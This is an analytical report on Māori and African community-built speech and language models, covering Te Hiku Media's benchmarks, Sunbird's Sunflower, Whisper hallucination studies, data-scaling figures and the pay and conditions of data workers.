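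The same paper compares the model with several versions of Whisper and Meta's MMS. Duncan and colleagues find such comparisons useful for strategy, but care more about progress on the separate parts of the test. There are several reasons not to rely on the comparisons. Te Hiku wrote the test, and both the test and the training transcripts follow its own rules on spelling and numbers, so an outside system may lose marks for style. The paper doesn't report whether the training data included other interviews with the same elders, an overlap that would make the test easier for Te Hiku's model. The recordings are weighted towards the speech of the far north, as the team acknowledges, and men dominate the bilingual part because they do most of the speaking at the gatherings where Te Hiku recorded it.

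Outsiders can't check how much any of this matters, because Te Hiku does not release Te Taumata. It says it made the test mainly for its own language community and wants to protect that community's sovereignty. This is a serious reason, since the recordings include elders talking about their upbringing, going to war and forgotten plants that people used for pain. Secrecy also prevents companies from training on the answers. But Te Hiku could still score other people's systems on the test, and it says that people working on Māori speech recognition do contact it to share tools and benchmarks. A regular arrangement, perhaps with a university archive as referee, would let outsiders confirm the results without giving anyone the files.

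### Checks from outside

Most people see a higher accuracy figure than the one in the paper. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on Nvidia's blog, gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, repeats that figure and adds 82% for bilingual speech. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) applies the same 92% to transcription, pronunciation feedback and synthetic speech together, though no single percentage can describe three such different tasks, and calls Te Hiku's tools the best in the world. None of the three reports describes a test by anyone but Te Hiku, so the repetition adds no evidence. If 92% means a word error rate of 8%, it is a little better than the 10% in the paper, and could come from a later model. At 82%, roughly one word in six is wrong, which matters because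 much everyday Māori conversation is bilingual.

Others have started to try the tools on different recordings. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a trial by the university's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound, whose recordings differ from Te Hiku's in dialect and quality. It reports that the transcription tool does very well on Te Hiku's own broadcasts, as one would expect from a model trained on them. In September 2024 RNZ, the public broadcaster, announced terms for sharing recordings with Te Hiku that include a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use.

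In the most detailed outside measurement, Watson and colleagues tested the pronunciation scores from Arero, the Te Hiku engine that also feeds the Rongo app. Trainee teachers at Auckland had recorded a pepeha, a short formal introduction that names the speaker's mountains, harbours and meeting house. Across 304 of these recordings, the correlation between Arero's scores and human marks was only 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two sets of marks therefore share only about 5% of their variation. Similar systems for English reach correlations from 0.7 to more than 0.9.

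The human markers were partly to blame. When the researchers checked 40 recordings closely, they found that 19 speakers had mispronounced the "ng" in *ngā* and the markers had missed it. Many recordings came from phones with background noise, and fluency also affects Arero's scores, though the markers ignored it. But Arero also gave low scores to several sounds in the model recording that students were supposed to copy, which is hard to blame on the markers. Watson and colleagues conclude that automatic marking is feasible, which is optimistic given these results. They also say that nobody has yet established how much variation in Māori pronunciation is acceptable, so teachers have no agreed standard for a machine to apply.

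No public test compares Te Hiku's recogniser with the latest systems from large companies, but one measures how well those systems transcribe Māori. In September 2026, *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues) tested several of them on FLEURS and, for languages where it was available, Common Voice. It measured the character error rate, which applies the word error formula to letters and is usually much lower than the word error rate. If a system leaves one macron out of a ten-word sentence with 50 letters, the word error rate is 10% and the character error rate is 2%.

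| System | Developer | Character error rate on Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual, large version | Meta | 7.8% |
| MMS | Meta | 9.0% |
| Whisper, fine-tuned on Māori | OpenAI, adapted by Singh and colleagues | 10.1% |
| Whisper | OpenAI | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | Alibaba | 42.2% |
| Cohere Transcribe | Cohere | 74.6% |

The last two figures are inflated because they count differences in punctuation and capitals, and not every system supports every language in the comparison. Even so, a system released in 2026 can be close to useless for Māori. Meta's systems are much better. Te Hiku's word error rate of 8–10% on lively conversation looks good beside a character error rate of 7.8% on sentences read aloud, but the recordings and the units both differ. Te Hiku's model is also known to have got worse on FLEURS. Singh and colleagues describe FLEURS as the work of expert translators and native speakers,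 but what Te Hiku's specialists heard did not match that description.

ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice software, advertises a word error rate of 3.1% on FLEURS on its sales page *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*. The page doesn't make clear whether the figure is for Māori or for the product in general. If it is for Māori, commercial systems may already have caught up with or overtaken Te Hiku on read speech.

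Singh and colleagues also cut Whisper's character error rate by about two-fifths by training it further on a modest amount of Māori speech. Chandran's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (2023) reports that OpenAI had trained the original model on 1,381 hours of Māori from the web. Te Hiku has also tried fine-tuning Whisper. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a brief summary of a post by the team, reports that training on Te Hiku's data improved the model significantly, but that the team would not use the result because of the ethics of how OpenAI had built Whisper. Te Hiku may therefore have given up some accuracy on ethical grounds, but it is impossible to tell how much.

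### Synthetic voices

Te Hiku has also built text-to-speech tools. Keith, Leoni and colleagues (2024), in *Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for te Reo Māori and ‘Ōlelo Hawaiʻi*, explain that two people prompted the work. One was a woman who cannot speak and wanted to talk to her family and friends in Māori. The other was a Hawaiian language scholar who had gone blind and had no software that could read Hawaiian to him. Some blind Māori users had been making do with a Spanish screen reader, because Māori and Spanish share many sounds.

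The team used the same overlap. They trained a small model on 99 hours of recordings of a Spanish speaker from LibriVox, a collection of public-domain audiobooks. They fine-tuned it on 5.5 hours of a Māori man's speech, then 2.4 hours of a Māori woman's, and finally 58 minutes of a Hawaiian woman's. The model has about seven million parameters, which makes it small enough to run offline on the tablet that many non-speaking people use, where it generates speech about twice as fast as it plays.

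Keith and colleagues call this work in progress and report faults. The man's voice made noises around punctuation, probably because some recordings were made outside a studio. The Hawaiian voice stressed some words as a Māori speaker would. Longer sentences caused delays. The team had relied on its own judgement of the voices and had not yet collected opinion scores from native speakers.

Another drawback of Te Hiku's voice, for Māori elsewhere, was that it sounded like the far north. In a project description, the University of Waikato praises the voice's quality and asks what would happen if the tribes of Waikato or Maniapoto wanted voices of their own. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist there, supervised a master's student, Kingsley Eng, who built such a voice. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), Telkom University's copy of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes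 how Eng built it.

Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language mentor, agreed to be the voice. She read passages from books, which gave 4.5 hours of audio. She then read a list of sentences and words, some very rare, that the linguist Peter Keegan had drawn up. After cleaning, Eng had 7 hours and 45 minutes of audio. He found that the model learned much better when he first converted the text into symbols for its sounds, using rules he adapted from an open-source program. Of the three open-source designs he tried, the best was Piper, which Te Hiku had also used and which runs offline.

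The synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. For a voice, the figure usually means that someone ran its speech through a recogniser and counted the words that came back wrong. It depends partly on how good the recogniser is, which the article doesn't go into, and it can't be set beside Te Hiku's 10%, which measures how well a machine understands people. The listening test is easier to interpret. Eng and Keegan played human and synthetic clips to 68 fluent speakers, who told them apart 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose the listeners really recognised a share *p* of the clips and guessed the rest:

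*p* + (1 − *p*) ÷ 2 = 65%, so *p* = 30%

On that assumption, they could tell whether the voice was Katipa's in about three clips in ten, although some of them were her relatives. Neither measure tests whether the voice sounds like a Waikato speaker, which was the reason for building it, but a voice that fluent speakers often mistake for Katipa's presumably has her accent. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026), Keegan says that the richness of the language comes through in dialects, in ways a general form doesn't always capture.

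### What Google's gift changes

The project started with an email from Google on a Saturday night, offering Keegan money he had not asked for. He wondered whether it was a hoax. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) calls the gift unrestricted and substantial, and says the university cannot disclose the amount. Google gave it the heading "Protocols for responsible Māori language technologies" but took no ownership share. The gift paid for Eng's work over a summer, for Māori language experts and for Katipa's time.

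The gift has little effect on who controls the finished tool. Google has no claim on the recordings or the model, and it can't switch off the program, which runs offline. Keegan has not released the model publicly. He is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, because he thinks they should be its guardians, not the university. The voice is legally Katipa's in New Zealand, but Keegan regards it in Māori terms as a treasure from her ancestors. The model can presumably make Katipa, who is well known, appear to say anything, which is another good reason not to post it online.

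There is no sign that the gift silenced Keegan either. In the university's own announcement of it, he says Māori can't rely on a large international company to save their language. He had spent six months at the company's head office about 14 years earlier.

The gift matters more for who gets to build such a voice. Keegan calls the project a template for other tribes and has offered to help them. The method is cheap and open enough to copy, but the next tribe will need its own speaker, linguist and engineer, and can't count on a gift from Google. Outsiders can't work out what the template costs, because the size of the gift is secret. The running costs are uncertain too, since Catalyst IT, a company in Wellington, has donated the hosting and computing for one year. Te Hiku started with more secure funding. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation* reports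 a state award of NZ$13 million in 2019, which pays for Te Hiku's language technology programme, Papa Reo, over seven years.

### Use, and the revival of the language

Te Hiku uses its recogniser to transcribe its own broadcasts and archive, and the community has also asked for captions. Other people can use the recogniser through Kaituhi, within the limits of Te Hiku's licence. Rongo plays a phrase for the learner to repeat and marks the words that need practice, so shy beginners can make mistakes in private. The Waikato voice has hardly any users to study yet.

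It is unknown whether these projects have led people to speak more Māori. Studies of the tools measured error rates, sound quality and marks, but none followed learners who used Rongo and a similar group who did not. National figures don't settle the question, because a change in the definition of a speaker could easily hide the effect of an app. Estimates of the share of New Zealanders who speak Māori range from 1.5% in Duncan and colleagues' paper, which counts the highly proficient, to 7.9% in Watson and colleagues' study, which counts those who speak it at least fairly well.

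There are also reasons to expect modest effects. *The Potential Role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Early Te Reo Māori* (Moselen, 2024), a thesis on how young children learn the language, reports that 34% of Māori adults are fluent but only a small proportion speak it fluently at home with their children. Moselen attributes this to language trauma, structural barriers and the low value society places on Māori. A more accurate recogniser doesn't remove any of these causes. It can help parents who already want old recordings to find them, and Rongo can help with embarrassment about pronunciation, which is a real problem, though a smaller one than trauma.

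The large companies' tools have improved, and by May 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could all write fluent Māori in the standard form that schools teach. Keegan concedes that such models work well, but objects that their makers took Māori text without asking and that Māori do not own the result. For written Māori, the argument for community tools now depends less on quality than on ownership and on preserving dialects, which the standard form could gradually push out.

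Keegan next wants a language model for each tribe, but there is little material for them. A University of Waikato report on building models under Māori control lists among its sources the Bible, historic newspapers, the Māori parts of parliamentary debates and the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about tribes. Any one tribe could claim only a fraction of this material as its own.

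## Do small organisations' models match those of the large companies?

Te Hiku Media built its recogniser for its own people and does not argue that everyone should work the same way, but Gebru does. She told the AI Now Institute that someone who wants to help radiologists should collect scans and decide exactly what the model is to look for, not promise a superhuman doctor. DAIR is now setting up the federation of small language organisations that she proposed, and its *Huniki Federation* page uses the slogan "Outperform the mega-models." Members include Lesan, Ghana NLP and Lelapa AI.

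Gebru argues that a defined task is easier to test, that people who know the context collect better data, and that one giant model serves most languages badly. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Testing a defined task

Gebru's main example is Whisper. Older speech recognisers misheard words, she says, but they didn't make up whole passages.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. The researchers ran more than 13,000 short clips from AphasiaBank through it. AphasiaBank is a research collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In 38% of those cases the invented text was harmful, for example because it described violence or implied a false authority. The rate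 was higher for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia tend to. The "terror knife" passage comes from this study, though Gebru retells it loosely. In the published version, the speaker was talking about a boy and an umbrella.

Whisper's design leads it to invent sentences during pauses. One part converts sound into numbers. Another part writes the transcript a word or word fragment at a time, using both the sound and learned patterns of which words usually follow which. During a pause there is almost no sound to use, so the patterns determine the output, producing a fluent sentence such as "thank you for watching". Its training data also included very few examples in which the right answer was to write nothing.

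This supports Gebru only in part. The weakness comes more from the recogniser's design than from the number of languages it covers, because a single-language recogniser that generated text in the same way would have it too.

Whisper was still the most widely used open speech model in September 2026, with about 4.6 million downloads a month for its large version, according to Zolkepli (2026) in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*. On 42 clips of empty-room noise, that version wrote words 61.9% of the time. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports the same problem in Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and two other recent speech models, which produced text for 25–29% of clips that contained only noise. These figures are much higher than Koenecke and colleagues' 1% because they come from clips with no speech, whereas Koenecke and colleagues used recordings of people talking.

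Researchers have found several ways to reduce the fault. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80% without making Whisper worse at recognising speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) lowered the rate from 87% to 27% in the large version by adjusting the model's internal values while it was running (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*).

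Zolkepli showed why it is risky to judge a repair only by how a model handles silence. He compared the original model with his own best version and with one that the developer Mesolitica had fine-tuned for Malay, partly on recordings without speech.

| Version of Whisper | Wrote words over room noise | Recovered phrases that were really there |
|---|---|---|
| Original, large version | 61.9% | 69.8% |
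| Mesolitica's Malay version | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

Mesolitica's training made the model write less in general, even when somebody was talking. On real Malaysian speech, its word error rate was 60.7%, against 31.8% for the original model, though the test didn't specify the language for either one. Zolkepli trained his version on both silence and real speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. It still produced words for 47.8% of a set of recordings without voices, which he had collected because they had made a model fail.

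The evidence here supports Gebru's claim about testing. The only correct transcript of a silent recording is an empty one, so researchers could count how often the fault occurred and check each repair. But in the Malay case, a narrower, local model did worse on local speech than the general model it came from.

In *Towards Model as a Library*, Fendji (2026) proposes narrowing the task to recognising only the words that a survey needs, such as the names of crops. A community would record five to ten examples of each word. A small program on a phone would then compare a farmer's speech with those recordings and reject anything that isn't close enough. The program could not invent a sentence, but it could mistake one crop for another. Fendji has not yet tested its accuracy.

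### Who collects better data?

In 2022 Meta released No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a single model that translates between 200 languages. Meta said it gave "high-quality results" for 55 African languages, at a time when widely used translation tools covered fewer than 25. Meta trained it on existing translations, on pairs of sentences with matching meanings that software had found on the web, and on artificial pairs made by machine-translating text from one language into another. It tested the model on FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into each language. FLEURS, the speech test that Te Hiku found so faulty, takes its sentences from the same family of test sets.

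*Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru, 2023) examined the data for three languages of Ethiopia and its neighbours. About half of the Amharic sentences came with a web address. A fifth of these came from eight websites, none of which publishes Amharic written by people. One of the largest was a Turkish railway news site, which suggests that the "Amharic" was the output of a tool such as Google Translate. A model trained on such text learns the translation tool's mistakes.

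Hadgu and colleagues also found problems in the test. When they ran Amharic sentences from FLORES-200 through Google Translate, some of the English output matched the test's English exactly, so the people hired to translate the test may have used Google Translate and then edited its output. The researchers could not prove this, and the same matches could occur if Google had trained on the test, which is public. The test's sentences also mention Trafalgar Square and Harvard Law School but almost no people or places that matter in Ethiopia.

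Other parts of the audit are less damaging. Only 1.2% of the Amharic sentences, 2% of the Tigrinya and 3.2% of the Afaan Oromo were in the wrong language, which is respectable for text collected automatically. Hadgu and colleagues do not compare these error rates with those in any small organisation's data.

For Twi, which has about nine million speakers in Ghana, they compared translations from NLLB, Google Translate and Khaya, Ghana NLP's translator. NLLB has separate settings for "Akan" and "Twi", as if these were different languages. The "Akan" setting is for the Asante dialect and the "Twi" setting is for Akuapem, but both are dialects of Twi, and both belong to the Akan people. The scores use BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

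| System | Into Twi, everyday | Into Twi, news | Into English, everyday | Into English, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaya | 15.2 | 8.5 | 29.7 | 8.3 |
| Google Translate | 15.6 | 8.6 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
| NLLB, "Akan" setting | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| NLLB, "Twi" setting | 8.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.4 |

Khaya was far better than NLLB on everyday sentences and about level with Google, but it came last when translating news into English. Azunre's group had built the test of everyday language, and the paper doesn't say whether Khaya had been trained on similar sentences. Hadgu and colleagues also chose an NLLB version with 600 million parameters because it was close in size to some of Google's models, although Meta had published one more than five times as large. The table is good evidence that Meta's claim of high quality was too broad in 2023. It is weaker evidence that the small organisation had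 the better translator, because Khaya matched Google in only three of the four columns.

Knowing the local context helps people find data that a web crawler can't. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, scanned out-of-print books and schoolbooks. It also transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from the radio station Simba FM.

Small, local datasets can be of poor quality too. A researcher working with the language non-profit CLEAR Global trained a speech recogniser on about 140 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, and adding more data barely improved it. Some recordings had no transcript, and the same accented letter was encoded in two different ways. The best word error rate was 25%. In *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages*, Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues also warn against putting quantity before quality. Having someone who reads the language check the data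 matters more than the size of the organisation that collects it.

### How badly do the giant models serve most languages?

The large companies' models support few African languages. Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, reviewed the documentation of 20 language models and found support for 42 of the continent's 2,000 or so languages. Only four of these (Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy) were supported by all the multilingual models in one group. The models handled three of the 23 African scripts in current use. Developers often don't document which languages their models support, so the review probably misses some that a model can handle without documented support.

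Tests show large differences between languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than it did on average in the African languages, and translation was the hardest task. But Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English.

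Results for speech are worse. For Bambara, Mali's most widely spoken language, *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports word error rates of 107% to 123% for every tested version of Whisper, meaning that each made more errors than there were words to transcribe. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) reports the same problem in other African languages that speech models officially support.

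Language models are also at a disadvantage in many African languages because they split a sentence into more tokens than they would in English. In the *Proceedings of the 7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* (2026), Lundin, Zhang and colleagues report that, on an exam in 16 African languages, ten models were less accurate in languages that needed more tokens. They also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better in every language and had narrowed the gap that earlier models showed.

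So Gebru's third claim is right for most of Africa's languages, but much less certain for the dozen or so largest, which have most of the speakers.

### Tests in which small teams came out ahead

Sunbird AI's result is the strongest. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, for nearly all of Uganda's 40 or so languages. Sunbird AI built them by continuing the training of Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 750 million characters of its own text. This further training took eight hours on eight chips for the larger model.

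They then asked a language model to write 100 English sentences on 20 everyday subjects, including bank transactions, farming advice and public transport. Professional translators put the sentences into 31 Ugandan languages. The main score was chrF, which resembles BLEU but compares strings of letters, making it fairer to languages that build long words from many parts. The scores below are averages over the 31 languages, on a scale of 0 to 100.

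| System | Into English, chrF | Into English, BLEU | Into Ugandan languages, chrF | Into Ugandan languages, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, 32 billion | 43.5 | 20.6 | 35.7 | 7.6 |
| Sunflower, 14 billion | 41.9 | 19.6 | 36.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 40.8 | 18.6 | 30.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 35.4 | 14.9 | 23.5 | 6.5 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 34.7 | 13.5 | 24.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30.8 | 11.3 | 23.7 | 5.9 |

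Sunflower had the best average chrF in 24 of the 31 languages, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the larger or smaller model achieved this. In one example, ChatGPT was asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, but it took the word for passport to mean kilometres and tried to work out a distance, while Sunflower explained which office to go to.

Sunflower's lead in translation did not extend to general knowledge. On a multiple-choice test in Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Luganda, the larger Sunflower model scored 41.7% and GPT-4o scored 64.8%. Akera and colleagues took the GPT-4o score from another study. Volunteers who tried Sunflower found that it didn't understand slang, sometimes made up facts and sometimes answered in the wrong language. For example, it could reply in Acholi to questions in Dopadhola, a related language for which there was little training text.

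The African Languages Lab is a group of researchers based mostly at American universities. In *The African Languages Lab*, published in July 2026, Issaka, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta with only one billion parameters, to translate from English. They tested it against Google Translate on FLORES-200. Of the 22 languages that both systems covered, the small model scored higher in six, including Yoruba (30.9 against 21.1 on a version of chrF) and Twi (46.8 against 31.5), with smaller margins in the other four. Google scored higher in the remaining 16, sometimes by a very wide margin, as in Kinyarwanda (70.3 against 24.7). Averaged over the 22 languages, the small model scored 36.4 and Google 44.1.

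Issaka and colleagues conclude that data, not model size, holds these languages back. They may be right, but they tried only one size of model, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Their own collection has slightly more Kinyarwanda than Sesotho text, yet the model beat Google in Sesotho. Still, the experiment shows how well a tiny model can do. Fine-tuning raised Llama's Swahili score from 9.0 to 72.3, close to Google's 75.8.

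Small groups in Mali have outperformed every model from the big multilingual projects at recognising Bambara speech. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* ranks 37 systems, and the best are large companies' models that the Malian groups Djelia and RobotsMali fine-tuned. Djelia's fine-tuned Whisper, one of its weaker entries, cut the word error rate from 107% to 59%, which is a large improvement, but the model is still too inaccurate for most purposes.

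Lelapa AI's InkubaLM comes closest in Africa to what Gebru has in mind. Released in 2024, it has 400 million parameters and was trained on curated text in Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Fendji, an admirer, writes that it matches or exceeds much larger models on tasks in those languages. Akera and colleagues, who had a rival model to promote, found it far behind GPT-4o. On the general knowledge test in Swahili, it scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing among four answers, while GPT-4o scored 77.4%. Its average of 24% over the three test languages is not a fair measure, because it was never meant to handle the other two, Luganda and Kinyarwanda. In Swahili it scored slightly higher than two much larger general models, Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but the other open models in the test scored between 28% and 50%.

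### How much data is enough?

CLEAR Global published some of the first figures on how many hours of speech a small organisation needs to record to build a speech recogniser for an African language. In the project, which the Gates Foundation funded until March 2026, teams fine-tuned open speech models on different amounts of data and measured the word error rate each time.

| Language and base model | Hours of speech | Word error rate |
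|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda, Whisper | 100 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda, Whisper | 200 | 9.8% |
| Kinyarwanda, Wav2Vec-BERT | 250 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda, Wav2Vec-BERT | 500 | 9.6% |
| Swahili, Wav2Vec-BERT | 200 | 9.7% |
| Swahili, Wav2Vec-BERT | 400 | 8.8% |
| Zulu, Wav2Vec-BERT | 250 | 16.3% |

Across all the languages, CLEAR Global estimates that each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by about 19%. To halve the errors, a team would therefore need *n* doublings, where:

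0.81ⁿ = 0.5, so *n* ≈ 3.3

That is nearly ten times as much speech. CLEAR Global offers the estimate as an illustration because it covers few languages. In the table, doubling gives gains of 10–12%, smaller than the estimate, probably because the first hours help most.

The figures are encouraging for small groups. A modest grant can pay for a hundred or two hundred hours of clean speech, and a recogniser that gets one word in ten wrong is useful for many things. Sunbird's Kinyarwanda version of Whisper runs on a graphics card that costs about $1,600 and transcribes a minute of speech in nine seconds. But the recordings had one clear speaker at a time and no background noise. With 120 hours of noisy Fulani, the best error rate was 40%. Lelapa's isiXhosa dataset has only ten hours, so anyone using it would have to add data or accept many errors.

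### What the large companies' models contribute

Every leading result above except InkubaLM's started from a model that a large company had trained. African researchers now build even on NLLB, which Hadgu and colleagues criticised sharply. In *AfriNLLB*, Moslem, Wassie and Abebe (2026) removed some of its layers, fine-tuned the rest on African languages and got a model of similar quality that ran more than twice as fast. A Nigerian team publishing in the *Proceedings of the 7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* fine-tuned NLLB on 13,865 community-gathered Efik sentence pairs and got BLEU scores of 27 into Efik and 31 into English.

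The choice of base model can matter as much as the local data. *WaxalNet* (2026) compares several models fine-tuned on the same spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. The average character error rate was 17.7% and 13.6% for two versions of Whisper, 10.7% for Meta's MMS and 9.8% for the best version of Meta's newer Omnilingual. A version of Omnilingual performed best in every language. A team that had spent the previous two years improving a Whisper-based recogniser could have gained more by switching models.

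Large models, such as Omnilingual with its more than 1,600 languages, also cover languages that no small organisation works on. Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, surveyed 734 research papers and found that more than 70% of the African languages and dialects the papers mention appear in fewer than five. Most speakers of those languages would wait a long time for a local team. But a speech recogniser that gets more words wrong than right is no help to them, so coverage matters only above some minimum quality.

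A Malaysian may use Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil in one sentence, and Zolkepli says that developers choose Whisper partly because it can handle a change of language mid-sentence. Having only single-language models would fail these speakers. Te Hiku had to train on English as well as Māori for the same reason. Sunbird put all of Uganda's languages into one model because what the model learns from a well-documented language improves its handling of a related language with little text. NLLB's developers expected the same benefit from combining languages from around the world. The disagreement is over how wide a range of languages one model should cover, and Sunflower's results suggest that a country or region is a good size for translation.

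### Why the results conflict

Akera and colleagues wrote their own test, and Azunre's group had compiled the everyday Twi sentences. An organisation that knows which situations its users face is well placed to choose test material, and Sunbird's subjects are more realistic than subjects such as Trafalgar Square. But a developer also tends to collect training data and test data in similar ways, which favours its own model, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

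Translated tests are a second problem. FLORES-200 and Sunbird's test were both translated from English, and a language model wrote the English sentences for Sunbird's. Alabi and colleagues note that many of the reasoning tests for African languages are translations too. Translated text tends to follow English in its structure and subject matter, and the large companies' models are strongest in English. Scores can be quite different on everyday language. Fendji cites a test of West African Pidgin in which models scored between 76 and 83 on the standardised variety that the BBC uses, but about 54 on the Pidgin that people speak at home. Most speech tests also use read-aloud speech rather than conversation.

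The choice of score can change the winner, and Issaka and colleagues published several scores for each language. Their small model beats Google Translate in six languages by chrF and in 11 by BLEU. It also wins in six by AfriCOMET, a model trained on human judgements of African translations, but these are nearly all different from the six by chrF. Yoruba is the only language in which it wins on all three scores. The human translation used as the reference is not always better than the machine's. In one study at the same workshop, speakers of three out of five African languages mostly preferred the raw machine translation to the version that Wikipedia editors had corrected.

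The commercial models in these comparisons are often old. Sunbird tested four in October 2025, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, though the closest rival, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was newer. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* of October 2026 still used Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) notes that earlier studies left out models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both were about a year old when it appeared. Testing is getting broader, and small groups are doing some of it. In *Nsanku* (2026), Ghana NLP set out to measure 19 language models on 43 Ghanaian languages, most of which had never had a public test. AfriVox-v2 includes Gemini 3 Flash. None of these comparisons includes a flagship model from the second half of 2026, so they probably understate how well general models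 now handle the largest African languages.

### How long a lead lasts

Nobody has run the same test on the same small model year after year, so the evidence comes from single points in time. In Sunbird's table, GPT-4o trailed Sunflower by 8.1 points when translating into English, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was about a year newer, trailed by 2.7. Gemini's gap was also half as large as GPT-4o's when translating into Ugandan languages. The two models come from different companies, so this isn't a measured rate of progress, but a lead of that size could disappear within one or two releases.

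In Bambara speech recognition, however, the Malian groups were still ahead in February 2026, after Meta had released Omnilingual. But Meta's models did far better than Whisper, and *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* attributes this to a negligible amount of Bambara in their training data. If so little data makes that much difference, a company that collected a few hundred hours could close much of the remaining gap.

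Small teams can also shorten their lead by publishing their data. The African Languages Lab is releasing most of its collection for anyone, including Google, to use. Te Hiku avoids this by keeping its recordings private. Sunbird published its models, which helps other Ugandan developers immediately but also lets large companies study them or train on their output.

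## Are the people who make the data treated better?

The small organisations' best results depended on local speech and text, which people had to record, transcribe and check. Several projects say they treat these workers better than the mainstream industry does. The evidence ranges from a randomised trial to figures that an organisation publishes about itself.

### What fair treatment would have to mean

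The legal minimum wage is a weak standard for judging pay, because in many countries it is too low to live on. A living wage is an estimate of what a worker must earn locally for a basic but decent life. Estimates differ, partly because only some include food for the worker's family.

Workers also need some security, since a good wage is of limited use if the contract ends a month later. Content moderators, who decide whether violent or sexual material should stay online, need protection from that material, such as limits on exposure and a right to refuse a task. Workers need a way to challenge decisions and to organise without losing their jobs. Because data can earn money long after workers make it, some projects promise them a share of the later income.

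Even the hourly wage is harder to work out than it looks, because many platforms pay by the item. Suppose a platform pays $0.10 for an item that takes 90 seconds:

3,600 ÷ 90 = 40 items an hour, and 40 × $0.10 = $4 an hour

A platform can truthfully advertise $4 an hour even if its workers earn less. If a worker spends a third of her time on things the platform doesn't pay for, such as searching for tasks and reading instructions, she earns $2.67 an hour. If the platform also rejects one item in ten without paying, she earns $2.40. If she is self-employed, she also has to cover her own electricity and internet connection.

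### The usual conditions

Researchers who study working conditions often depend on employers for access. The Data Workers' Inquiry avoided this by making data workers the researchers. The Weizenbaum Institute, the Technical University of Berlin and DAIR launched it together, according to Dachwitz's *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*. Nineteen workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany chose their own questions, studied their workplaces with colleagues and published the results as films, comics, essays and podcasts. In an account for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the project's team reports that data workers in Nairobi admitted taking dangerous drugs to cope with psychological trauma. Workers may tell a colleague things they would not tell an outside researcher. But the inquiries do not use samples, so they cannot show how common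 these experiences are.

WageIndicator, a foundation that collects pay data, ran a small survey in Kenya with the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group, and published early results in *Life After Meta* (2026). Of the 57 people who answered, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, after adjustment for hours. Two in ten men and no women reached the Living Tariff, a stricter standard that adds the costs self-employed workers pay themselves, such as insurance, power and internet. The women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

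Nine in ten respondents were worried about the future, which is unsurprising because they volunteered to answer during mass layoffs. The pay figures are probably a little more reliable, but 57 people can't represent a whole country's data workers.

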